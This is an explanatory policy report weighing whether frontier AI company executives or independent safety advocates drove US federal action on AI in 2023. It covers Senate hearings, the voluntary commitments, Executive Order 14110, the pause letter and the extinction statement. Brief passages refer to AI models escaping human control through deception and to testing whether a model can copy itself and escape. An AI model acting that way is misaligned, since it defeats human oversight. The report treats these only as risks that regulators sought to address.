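# Company executives and independent safety advocates as causes of US federal action on AI in 2023

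## What Washington did about advanced AI in 2023

In 2023 the president, the vice president and the Senate majority leader began to treat frontier AI, and the companies that build it, as a subject for federal policy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the best known that year was OpenAI's GPT-4. Federal agencies had dealt with AI for years, but their work chiefly concerned research funding, discrimination by automated systems and the government's own use of the technology.

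Accounts of why the federal government acted on AI in 2023 tend to credit one of two groups. Some credit the leaders of AI companies, who came to Washington and asked for rules. Others credit outside advocates, who published open letters warning of disaster. A third explanation is that neither group mattered much, because ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had already drawn officials' attention to AI, and the government had plans of its own. A fourth is that the executives and the advocates were in effect one coalition, so it is a mistake to ask which of them caused the action. All four explanations concern causes, and each is compatible with any view of whether the policies were wise.

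### The federal acts in order

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Joe Biden dropped by. According to the White House, nine other senior officials took part, including the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's chief of staff. The group discussed how open the companies should be about their AI systems, how to test them, and how to protect them from attack. The officials also asked the companies to act in line with two existing government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (a set of principles from October 2022) and the AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency).

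Twelve days later, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of its "Oversight of A.I." hearings, where Altman suggested licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release AI models above some threshold. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts the 25 July hearing as the subcommittee's second and the full Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year.

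On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made non-binding promises on safety, security and trust, now known as the voluntary commitments. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House fact sheet, said that the administration was already developing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

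On 8 September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a future law. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that companies would need a license to work on models like GPT-4. On 13 September the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of nine private "AI Insight Forums" that ran until 6 December. Axios (2023) reported that more than 60 of the 100 senators came to the first one. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, put the figure above 65 and noted that around 60 percent of the invited speakers were well-known figures from large technology companies. Schumer asked the speakers whether government had a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

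The last and most consequential act was the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to make developers of very large models report to the government. A company had to describe its training runs, say who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it guarded them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release models. It also covered workers' rights, discrimination,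 consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, counted 181 AI-related federal bills that year, up from 88 in 2022, but only one that became law. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recorded targeted provisions but still no federal law with broad authority over AI, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the same gap in January 2026. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This report therefore mostly has to explain why officials took up frontier AI when they did, and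 why the White House first collected promises from companies and then issued an order.

### Who belongs to the two groups

"Company executives" here means the leaders of the firms building frontier AI in 2023, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The four men at the 4 May meeting are clear examples. IBM executive Christina Montgomery, who testified beside Altman, is not included because IBM was not a frontier firm and because she asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is close to the opposite of what Altman suggested.

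Independent safety advocates are people and organizations outside those firms who pressed for action on severe AI risks. Two documents drew public attention to them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, asking for a six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the extinction statement on 30 May, a single sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group also includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter and later attended Schumer's forum on "doomsday scenarios." Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, attended the forum too. Gary Marcus, the New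 York University emeritus professor who was the third witness on 16 May, fits the group less clearly because he focused more on persuasive lies and unreliable systems than on extinction.

The categories of company executive and independent advocate overlap in places. Elon Musk signed the pause letter but attended the first forum as the head of Tesla and X. People also dispute how independent some of the advocates were.

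Unions, civil rights organizations and consumer groups also pressed Washington on AI that year, mostly over harms already happening. Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July, the same month as the voluntary commitments, and the NAACP and the AFL-CIO both had seats at the second Insight Forum. Dividing all the influence between executives and safety advocates leaves these groups out.

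### Four outcomes that may have different causes

"Federal action" covers too much to have a single cause, so it helps to separate the attention officials gave AI, the kind of risk they focused on, the policy options they considered, and the decisions they made.

The simplest change was in how much attention officials gave AI. Political scientists call getting a problem onto officials' agenda "agenda-setting", and distinguish it from shaping or deciding the response. Counts of bills, hearings and senators at meetings measure attention loosely. The 181 bills that Stanford HAI counted included plans to train federal managers in AI, ban deceptive AI images of candidates and build a national research computing resource. The doubling of that total therefore shows that Congress had become interested in AI in general, but is little evidence of interest in frontier models.

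Officials who pay attention to AI can also worry about very different risks. At the May hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Marcus objected a few minutes later that employment was not Altman's worst fear. The White House's account of the 4 May meeting had listed the risks in general terms: safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The executive order of 30 October defined a class of dangerous models by whether they could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The focus had changed noticeably in under six months, and the people who caused that change were not necessarily those who got senators to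 hold the hearing.

On 16 May alone, senators heard proposals for a license for the most capable models, rules tied to particular uses, and a new Cabinet-level agency. A former congressional staffer recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* that members already had dozens of relevant proposals before them in early 2023, though much of the press portrayed Congress as behind on AI. Lawmakers then "started from scratch" anyway, and bills on privacy, competition and social media struggled to get noticed. So attention to an issue can surge while existing proposals go unused, which leaves room for someone to supply new ones.

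Washington made only two decisions about advanced AI in 2023, the voluntary commitments and the executive order, and both came from the White House. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework remained a policy option.

### What it means to have made a difference

Saying that a group caused one of these outcomes is a claim about its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that actor or act. For example, a man phones his sister on Monday to remind her of a bill due on Friday, and she pays it that evening. If she had a note in her calendar to pay it on Wednesday, she would have paid on time without the call, and the call's counterfactual effect was to get the bill paid two days earlier.

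Much of the disagreement about 2023 concerns the timing and content of federal action, since hardly anyone thinks Washington would have ignored advanced AI forever. Either group may have brought action forward by some months, turned it toward a different kind of risk, or supplied an option that nobody else would have. Someone can accept that the executives had no effect on whether the Senate held hearings and still think they had a large effect on what the hearings covered. The evidence has to be indirect, because nobody can rerun 2023 without the pause letter or Altman's testimony.

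### Two tests of a causal claim

Some federal action on AI came too early to have been caused by the pause letter or Altman's testimony. When Biden announced the commitments, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he listed what his administration had already done, including the AI Bill of Rights of the previous October and a February order directing agencies to protect the public from algorithms that discriminate. Stanford HAI dates the proposal of the AI for National Security Act, a bill about cyber defense tools for the Pentagon, to 22 March, the same day as the pause letter, so the letter cannot have caused that bill either.

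The test needs more care with documents that take months to write. Officials were already developing an executive order on 21 July, so whatever made them decide to write one had happened by then. That rules out the Insight Forums and the Senate framework as causes of the decision, though either could still have changed the text before Biden signed it in October. Passing the test proves little, because nearly every event in the spring and summer of 2023 came shortly before another.

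The second test is that a real cause should leave traces, such as an official citing it as a reason, a federal text reusing its wording, a staff member remembering it, or a memo in a file. The official record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains several. Blumenthal told Altman that the senators wanted him there because he had been constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls of AI as well as its promise. Hawley said that they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. Blumenthal also entered ten submissions into the record, including a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute dated the day before the hearing.

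That morning's hearing produced evidence for each of three explanations, but the evidence varies in strength. The chairman's explanation of his own invitation is decent evidence of why that witness was there. Hawley's remark is about the hearing as a whole, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a chatbot's importance. The memorandum shows that the institute wrote to the subcommittee and that the chairman accepted its submission, as he did those from a trade group, an engineers' society and a union member at Google's parent company.

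The record can make a group's influence look larger or smaller than it was. Politicians thank the people in front of them, as Biden did with company leaders on 21 July, so thanks are a poor measure of influence. A lot of persuasion also goes unrecorded. Blumenthal mentioned at the hearing that Altman and Montgomery had also met privately with senators, and Schumer kept the press out of his forums. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence against a claim of influence unless someone has looked where a record should exist.

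### What each explanation predicts

If company executives drove federal action, the main moves should follow their meetings and testimony, and officials should name them as the reason. Federal texts should contain ideas the executives proposed, such as a licensing threshold or the safety tests their firms were already running. Evidence that officials had written down the same ideas before any executive proposed them would count against this explanation.

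If the advocates drove federal action on AI, it should have jumped after each of their public statements, on 22 March and 30 May. The clearest sign would be officials starting to talk about extinction and loss of control after those dates, preferably with some reference to the statements or the people behind them. If officials spent the summer on deepfakes, fraud and jobs and didn't mention catastrophe, it would be hard to credit the advocates with much influence.

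If the third explanation is right, attention to AI should have risen from the end of 2022, before either group made its best-known moves, and spread to subjects neither group was pushing, such as copyright and campaign advertising. Official texts should also draw on the government's own earlier work. Those of 4 May and 30 October both do, citing the AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework. This is only modest support for the explanation, because governments often cite their own work.

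The coalition explanation is the hardest to test, because evidence pointing to either the executives or the advocates fits it. Supporting it requires evidence that the two groups shared money, staff or drafting, or signed each other's statements, preferably before any public action. Evidence that they wanted different things from Washington and got them at different times would weaken it.

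## The case that company executives drove it

Most of the case for the company executives rests on Sam Altman. He started visiting lawmakers within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and by June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January he spoke at an off-the-record breakfast that the Aspen Institute held for members of Congress, and previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. At OpenAI's offices that month he told Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that AI could cut the working week from five days to one. He also discussed ideas for regulation with Schumer on his trip for the 4 May White House meeting. Altman was talking to Congress about two months before the pause letter, so the timing is consistent with crediting him with federal action.

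There is less evidence of the other executives' dealings with Washington. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts, and that their companies coordinated their messages before the White House meeting. But Microsoft, Google, IBM and various start-ups disagreed about how much government interference they wanted.

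### The dinner and the hearing

On the evening of 15 May, Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol for about 60 House members. Altman spent two and a half hours answering questions and demonstrating ChatGPT. He had it write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. CNN (2023) reported that the guests came about equally from both parties and that most accepted that AI would need regulation. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes Silicon Valley, thought Altman had been most helpful in toning down the hype, by telling members that AI is a tool, not a creature, and that it helps with tasks, not jobs. Altman repeated both points to senators the next morning in nearly the same words.

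Blumenthal opened that hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record lists thirteen senators present, four from outside the subcommittee. Altman told them that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful, and suggested licensing and testing requirements. IBM's Montgomery wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses of AI, and a requirement that companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Gary Marcus complained that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to asking for trust, and argued that independent scientists should examine new systems before release.

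Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them." In earlier years, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google had testified only after threats of subpoenas. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* concluded that Altman had prevailed, and quoted reporters who found senators much gentler with him than with the other three. *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, attributed the politeness partly to both parties wanting his expertise on problems that had not happened yet.

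Sarah West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, thought the friendly hearing showed how well private events like the dinner had worked. But the guests at that dinner were House members, so it can't have done much to make the senators friendlier. Senator Mark Warner also hosted a dinner for Altman and more than a dozen other senators, but that was on the evening after the hearing. Other private meetings fit West's argument better. Senator Cory Booker, for example, mentioned while questioning Altman that the two had sat down together before.

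A few senators were tougher on Altman. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him to commit to not training models on musicians' work without their consent, and he did not clearly agree. Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned him that the subcommittee would look very harshly on technology that harms children. Some weeks later, Hawley said that Altman seemed different but that it was too early to be very complimentary about his company.

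### How asking for rules could move politicians

This shows that Altman had lawmakers' attention and, mostly, their goodwill. That would explain federal action only if his support led them to do something they would not have done anyway. People usually argue that it would because a company asking for regulation gives politicians credibility and protection from criticism.

A senator who wants to regulate a new technology can expect to hear that senators do not understand it and that their rules will hold back American business. Executives of the leading company in the field can answer both complaints. They know the technology better than anyone in Congress, and their warnings sound like an admission because their company seems to have the most to lose from strict rules. A senator can then repeat those warnings without looking like an alarmist or an enemy of innovation.

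At the hearing, Durbin remarked that many senators had based their careers on the idea that the economy thrives when government gets out of the way. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, got Altman to agree that AI tools should need a license and that a new agency should issue it. When IBM's Montgomery said she did not think a new agency was necessary, Graham cut her off several times and said he could not understand her position. Because the head of OpenAI agreed with him, a Republican could argue for a new federal regulator while IBM had to defend its opposition. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, started from the assumption that many members of Congress do not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway. He asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman replied that he loved his current job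 and offered to recommend other people.

This is good evidence that Altman's support made it easier for senators to favor regulation, but weaker evidence that it made them want regulation. Executives had also asked for regulation before 2023, but drew little attention. An IBM policy director told Bloomberg Government in *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) that Congress had to act, and IBM had already been calling for risk-based AI rules for more than three years. Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools, and in 2021 OpenAI sent its chief scientist to show lawmakers its image generator, DALL-E.

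Since the requests were old, something else must explain why they were received differently in 2023, and the obvious candidate is ChatGPT. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that public discussion of generative AI had advanced dramatically since its launch. A defender of the executives could plausibly reply that ChatGPT only made Altman worth listening to, and that Congress still needed him to tell it what to do. But then his influence depended on ChatGPT, and it explains what lawmakers considered better than it explains why they started paying attention.

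### Regulatory capture

A company's request for regulation counts as an admission only if the rules would hurt the company. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance, but the company still had its own interests. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that licensing and testing could favor established AI companies such as OpenAI. A large company can pay for lawyers and tests that a new competitor may be unable to afford.

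Schaake was describing a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules toward its own interests. If capture explains 2023, the executives supported federal action because they expected to shape it, and Washington acted in a way that suited them. Capture can be hard to see from outside. Robin Swanson, who worked on California's consumer privacy law, told the Los Angeles Times that technology interests had once asked to change just seven words of the long bill, an edit she said would have defeated its purpose (*Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*, 2023).

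Capture can explain opposite outcomes, so the outcome that occurred gives it little support. If Congress had passed a licensing law, critics could have said that OpenAI had shut out its competitors. Congress passed no such law, and ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists saw the lack of movement on legislation as a sign that the industry's campaign had worked. Both accounts could be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times, since Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was telling senators not to let ill-considered rules slow American AI down. Congress also had other reasons to do nothing. The Los Angeles Times article noted that the Senate was voting less often than it used to, and that a hard-right faction had weakened the Republican leadership's control of the House.

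A more specific version of the capture argument holds that executives influenced which risks officials worried about. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told the Associated Press after the hearing that fear of super-powerful systems was a distraction from harms already happening. Schaake made a similar complaint about Altman's warnings. The 16 May hearing is evidence against such an effect on officials, because the senators mostly weren't preoccupied with distant catastrophes. They asked about faked election information, songwriters' copyrights, local newspapers, children's safety and jobs. The title of the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023) reflects the same priorities. Altman did propose testing whether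 a model can copy itself and escape, but only after Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that some AI developers might kill everyone.

### Lobbying and the Insight Forum

The industry's formal lobbying was also large. According to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, 123 companies, universities and trade associations spent $94 million in the first quarter of 2023 on lobbying the federal government about issues that included AI. That total includes their lobbying on other subjects, so they spent less on AI alone, perhaps much less. OpenSecrets also counted 460 organizations lobbying on AI in all of 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before, which implies that there were fewer than 160 in 2022.

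Organizations hire lobbyists when they expect Congress to act, so lobbying would have increased even if lawmakers had taken up AI for their own reasons. The increase therefore isn't good evidence that lobbying caused Washington's interest. OpenAI also seems not to have gained its influence through a large lobbying operation. Its head of public policy led a team of five, and in July the company was still looking for a chief congressional lobbyist.

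Lawmakers disagreed about whether the executives' efforts had reached them. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told the Los Angeles Times that no technology company had lobbied her on what to do about AI, and that she had not heard of any other member being lobbied on it. Her account is hard to reconcile with Altman's hundred conversations unless a ChatGPT demonstration counts as education rather than lobbying, which is probably how many of the guests saw it. An anonymous person familiar with AI companies' dealings with Congress told the same newspaper that several senior people in Washington, including some who advised members, thought Altman seemed like a good guy and were inclined to let things play out. If that reaction was common, Altman's charm may have delayed legislation as much as it encouraged it.

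Executives were also the most prominent participants in Schumer's first Insight Forum, in September. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, listed about a dozen technology leaders there, including Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Satya Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, along with union leaders and civil society groups. Hawley called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age," as Fortune (2023) reported, and objected that it was held in private. But the forum came too late to have prompted the voluntary commitments or the decision to write an executive order.

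Lawmakers also heard from people other than the executives. Semafor reported that Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry of MIT had given House members a briefing the members described as an "AI 101 course." Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican in the group leading the Senate's AI work, told Bloomberg Law (*AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*, 2023) that the group's members were seeing hundreds of people. A hundred meetings is a lot for one chief executive, but many members of Congress who met Altman were probably hearing from plenty of other people too.

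### Whether senators took their ideas from the industry

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to trace the industry's influence on the Senate. Leach analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from all six of the subcommittee's "Oversight of A.I." hearings in 2023 and 2024, sorting witnesses by the interests they represented and grouping passages of one to six lines by theme. Three themes came up often among industry witnesses and again among senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values, in competition with China.

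Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which overstates the industry's share. In the text of the paper, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but the appendix lists 21 people, with eight classed simply as technology industry, three as partly industry and two as formerly industry. The industry share is therefore 38 percent if only the first eight count and 62 percent if all thirteen do. The thirteen include Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter. Only three of the 21 were leaders of companies building frontier AI in 2023: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Industry was better represented in the first three hearings, all held in 2023, where five of the nine witnesses were classed simply as technology industry.

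The harder problem is that senators sometimes made the industry's points before its witnesses did. Leach cites Durbin's remark that the technology's potential is enormous as an example of a senator accepting the industry's account of AI's benefits, but Durbin said this in his opening statement at the first hearing, before any witness had testified. Blumenthal had already mentioned curing cancer by then, and Altman brought it up afterwards. To illustrate inevitability, Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie is already out of the bottle, and then Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it in May, at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third.

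The theme of American values fits Leach's account better. Altman said in his opening statement that AI needed to reflect democratic values and that American leadership was therefore critical. Later that morning, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware contrasted AI that strengthens democracy with AI that serves the Chinese Communist Party. But Coons almost certainly knew about competition with China already.

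Senators may still have picked up these ideas from executives in private, from the press, or from years of earlier contact with the technology industry. Leach's study can't show where the ideas came from, because it does not compare what senators said at the hearings with what they had said before. People outside industry also raised these themes. Stuart Russell, another signatory of the pause letter, told the subcommittee that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

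All three themes in Leach's study work as arguments for going easy on AI companies. If senators did learn them from executives, that would help explain why Congress passed no frontier AI law, but not why the subcommittee held hearings or why the White House acted. In the clearest example, from the second hearing, Blumenthal said he did not think a pause in AI development was going to happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. A senator who believes that will turn down the advocates' main request but can still want licenses, which Blumenthal proposed a few weeks later.

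### What prompted the May hearing

The senators who called the hearing gave their own reasons for it. In his opening statement, Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. When he began his questions, he said that avoiding those past mistakes was "precisely the reason we are here today." Hawley pointed to the technology's sudden arrival. Neither senator credited a company with the idea in his opening remarks. Blumenthal said he invited Altman because Altman had been open about AI's pitfalls, which suggests that the subcommittee chose its subject first and then looked for witnesses.

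Blumenthal also proposed policies of his own before Altman spoke. He called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He wanted scorecards like nutrition labels, limits on some uses and legal liability for harm. When he asked about the scorecards, Altman agreed with the proposal, calling them a great idea.

Other committees were working on AI without Altman. While he testified, the Senate's homeland security committee was holding a hearing on the government's use of AI, and Senator Alex Padilla went back and forth between the two. Anna Lenhart, a former House staff member who worked on technology policy, said in the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023) that Congress had been talking about AI's harms "forever."

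Altman's private meetings with lawmakers, under way since January, leave some doubt about what led to the May hearing. A senator who left one worried about AI might later have attributed the worry to social media. But nobody involved has described the hearing as Altman's idea, and Blumenthal said that other industry leaders had already committed to come to later sessions. If Altman had declined, the subcommittee could probably have held much the same hearing with another witness. Marcus would still have argued for a new agency and for safety reviews before release, and Graham could still have compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a license. But Montgomery would say only that some AI tools might need one, so without Altman, Graham would have had no industry witness who agreed with him.

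## The case that independent advocates drove it

Altman had been talking to lawmakers since January 2023, yet the senators who questioned him in May mostly asked about more immediate harms. By the end of October, the White House had issued an order aimed partly at models that might help people build biological weapons or might escape human control. Safety advocates had been warning about such dangers for years, and that spring they publicized them in the pause letter and the extinction statement. The case for crediting them is that they turned a worry seen as eccentric into one that officials could discuss without embarrassment, and that some of them also reached important officials in private.

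### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on extreme risks from powerful technology since 2014. In its letter it complained of "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds." It asked AI companies for the six-month halt, and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. The institute also had longer-term requests, which its executive director repeated a year later in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024): safety rules audited by outside experts, regulators with real authority, legal liability for the harm AI causes, and public money for safety research.

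More than 1,000 technologists and researchers initially signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. Few signatories came from the leading AI companies. The institute dates the letter to 22 March, but officials in Washington probably noticed it a week later. On 30 March the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called it the letter "released yesterday."

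Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He thought many people were already anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers." His main goal was to "make people feel safe having the conversation" about whether to slow down.

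This could plausibly work on politicians. Suppose a senator privately fears that people will lose control of AI. Admitting it in February 2023 might have made her sound as if she had taken the idea from science fiction. By April, she could point to a letter about it signed by a thousand technologists and researchers, including one who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

People who worried about AI noticed the change at the time. The online forum thread *Widening Overton Window* was named after the range of opinions that people can voice respectably. Its opening post listed signs that this range was widening: major newspapers had covered the letter, several members of Congress had spoken about AI's risks, and a reporter had raised extinction at a White House briefing. One participant urged sympathetic organizations to use whatever political resources they had before the public "falls back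 asleep."

However, the pause had already failed to happen when Tegmark described his goal as starting a conversation, which is an easy goal to meet. The letter had asked for a real pause. He also made a stronger claim, that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate." The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) similarly credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, then listed congressional hearings and emergency White House meetings among the events since.

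All of those events came after the letter, but there is no sign that it made Blumenthal and Hawley call their first hearing. They gave other reasons for holding it, and neither credited the letter in his opening remarks. They clearly knew about the letter. The institute's memorandum went into the hearing record, and the senators asked about the proposed pause while Marcus, who had signed the letter, sat beside Altman, who disagreed with it.

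Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* concluded more cautiously that the organizers lost the fight for a pause but helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had backfired. He told Axios that its organizers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in dismissing them, and his complaint is about developers, so the letter may still have impressed officials.

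### Hinton and the extinction statement

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the harm AI might do. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

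His departure helped the advocates because critics could not easily accuse him of ignorance or, now that he had left, of promoting his employer's products. But the news broke on 1 May, only three days before the vice president met four chief executives at the White House. They may have discussed it, but it is unlikely to have prompted a meeting of that size.

Hinton was also among the first people to see the extinction statement, which said that reducing the risk "should be a global priority." *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the Center for AI Safety shared the statement with a few well-known experts, and that it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication.

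Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, deliberately kept the statement to 22 words so that experts could sign it even if they disagreed about which dangers mattered most or what to do about them. He thought that listing 30 possible interventions would dilute the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. His aim was close to Tegmark's, but many of the people he wanted to speak publicly worked at the companies.

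A one-sentence statement can attract a very wide range of signatories, but its influence on policy is hard to trace. This one did not ask for a license, a test or a new agency, so it contains no specific requests to compare with later federal texts. Any influence it had must have come through its signatories and the attention it drew to extinction.

The statement is awkward evidence for the advocates' influence because its signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a headline about a warning from top AI scientists, but its list of notable signatories began with the chief executives of top AI labs. Journalists also put the executives first. Roose's article in The New York Times opened with industry leaders warning about the technology they were building. Fortune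 ran the headline *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), and Good Morning America presented the statement as a warning from AI leaders.

If officials paid attention because the people building AI said it might kill everyone, then the executives were responsible for much of the statement's effect. Altman hardly needed the center's help to talk about catastrophe. He had been writing publicly about the dangers of superhuman AI since 2015, and a week before the statement he and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the one that monitors nuclear technology. But the center wrote the sentence and gathered the signatures, and without it the executives would have had nothing to sign. Altman could not have persuaded his main competitors, two of the most cited computer scientists alive and a long list of professors to endorse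 one sentence on the same day by himself.

The pause letter made news with hardly any support from the leading companies. Advocates could therefore get the attention of reporters and the White House press office without Sam Altman, though Elon Musk's signature helped.

### What the White House told reporters

Some advocates saw a change between March and May in how the White House talked about extinction. On 30 March a Fox News reporter told Jean-Pierre that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. According to the White House transcript, she answered that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt with a number of the challenges in the letter, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite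 pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." When he asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good, she and others in the room laughed.

The Center for AI Safety later wrote in its newsletter that Jean-Pierre had laughed at the notion of extinction risks from AI. The transcript supports a more favorable reading. The quotation came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, not the pause letter, and he had argued in Time magazine that a six-month pause was far too little. Jean-Pierre's first comment was about the reporter's delivery. She then said that the administration had seen the letter, understood its signatories' concerns and was taking the matter "very seriously," though she also looked glad to move on. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’*, she had earlier referred its question about the proposed pause to the National Security Council, the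 president's foreign policy and security staff, which gave no comment for more than 24 hours.

On 30 May a reporter asked her whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. She avoided the question. According to a transcript from the transcription company Rev (2023), she replied that AI is one of the most powerful technologies of our time and that the country must mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities. This was almost word for word a line from the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), published on 4 May. She then mentioned the meeting with the chief executives and described the new statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs." Musk had signed the pause letter, so she may have confused the two.

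A day later, John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, gave an answer that advocates could reasonably welcome when asked whether the council took the extinction warning seriously. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records him saying that officials had taken AI's promise and its challenges seriously since coming into office. He did not use the word extinction, but he too pointed to the meeting with the executives, and he ended, "we're taking this extremely seriously."

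The official position went from "very seriously" in March to "extremely seriously" in May, and both times the speaker supported it by citing something the administration had already done. The clearest difference is that nobody laughed at the question put to Kirby. That is some evidence for Tegmark's idea that the letter would make such questions respectable, but very weak evidence that officials had changed their plans.

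### The research plan

In the same newsletter, published about a week after the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety also noted that a new federal plan for AI research called for more work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It concluded that attitudes in the White House had changed rapidly.

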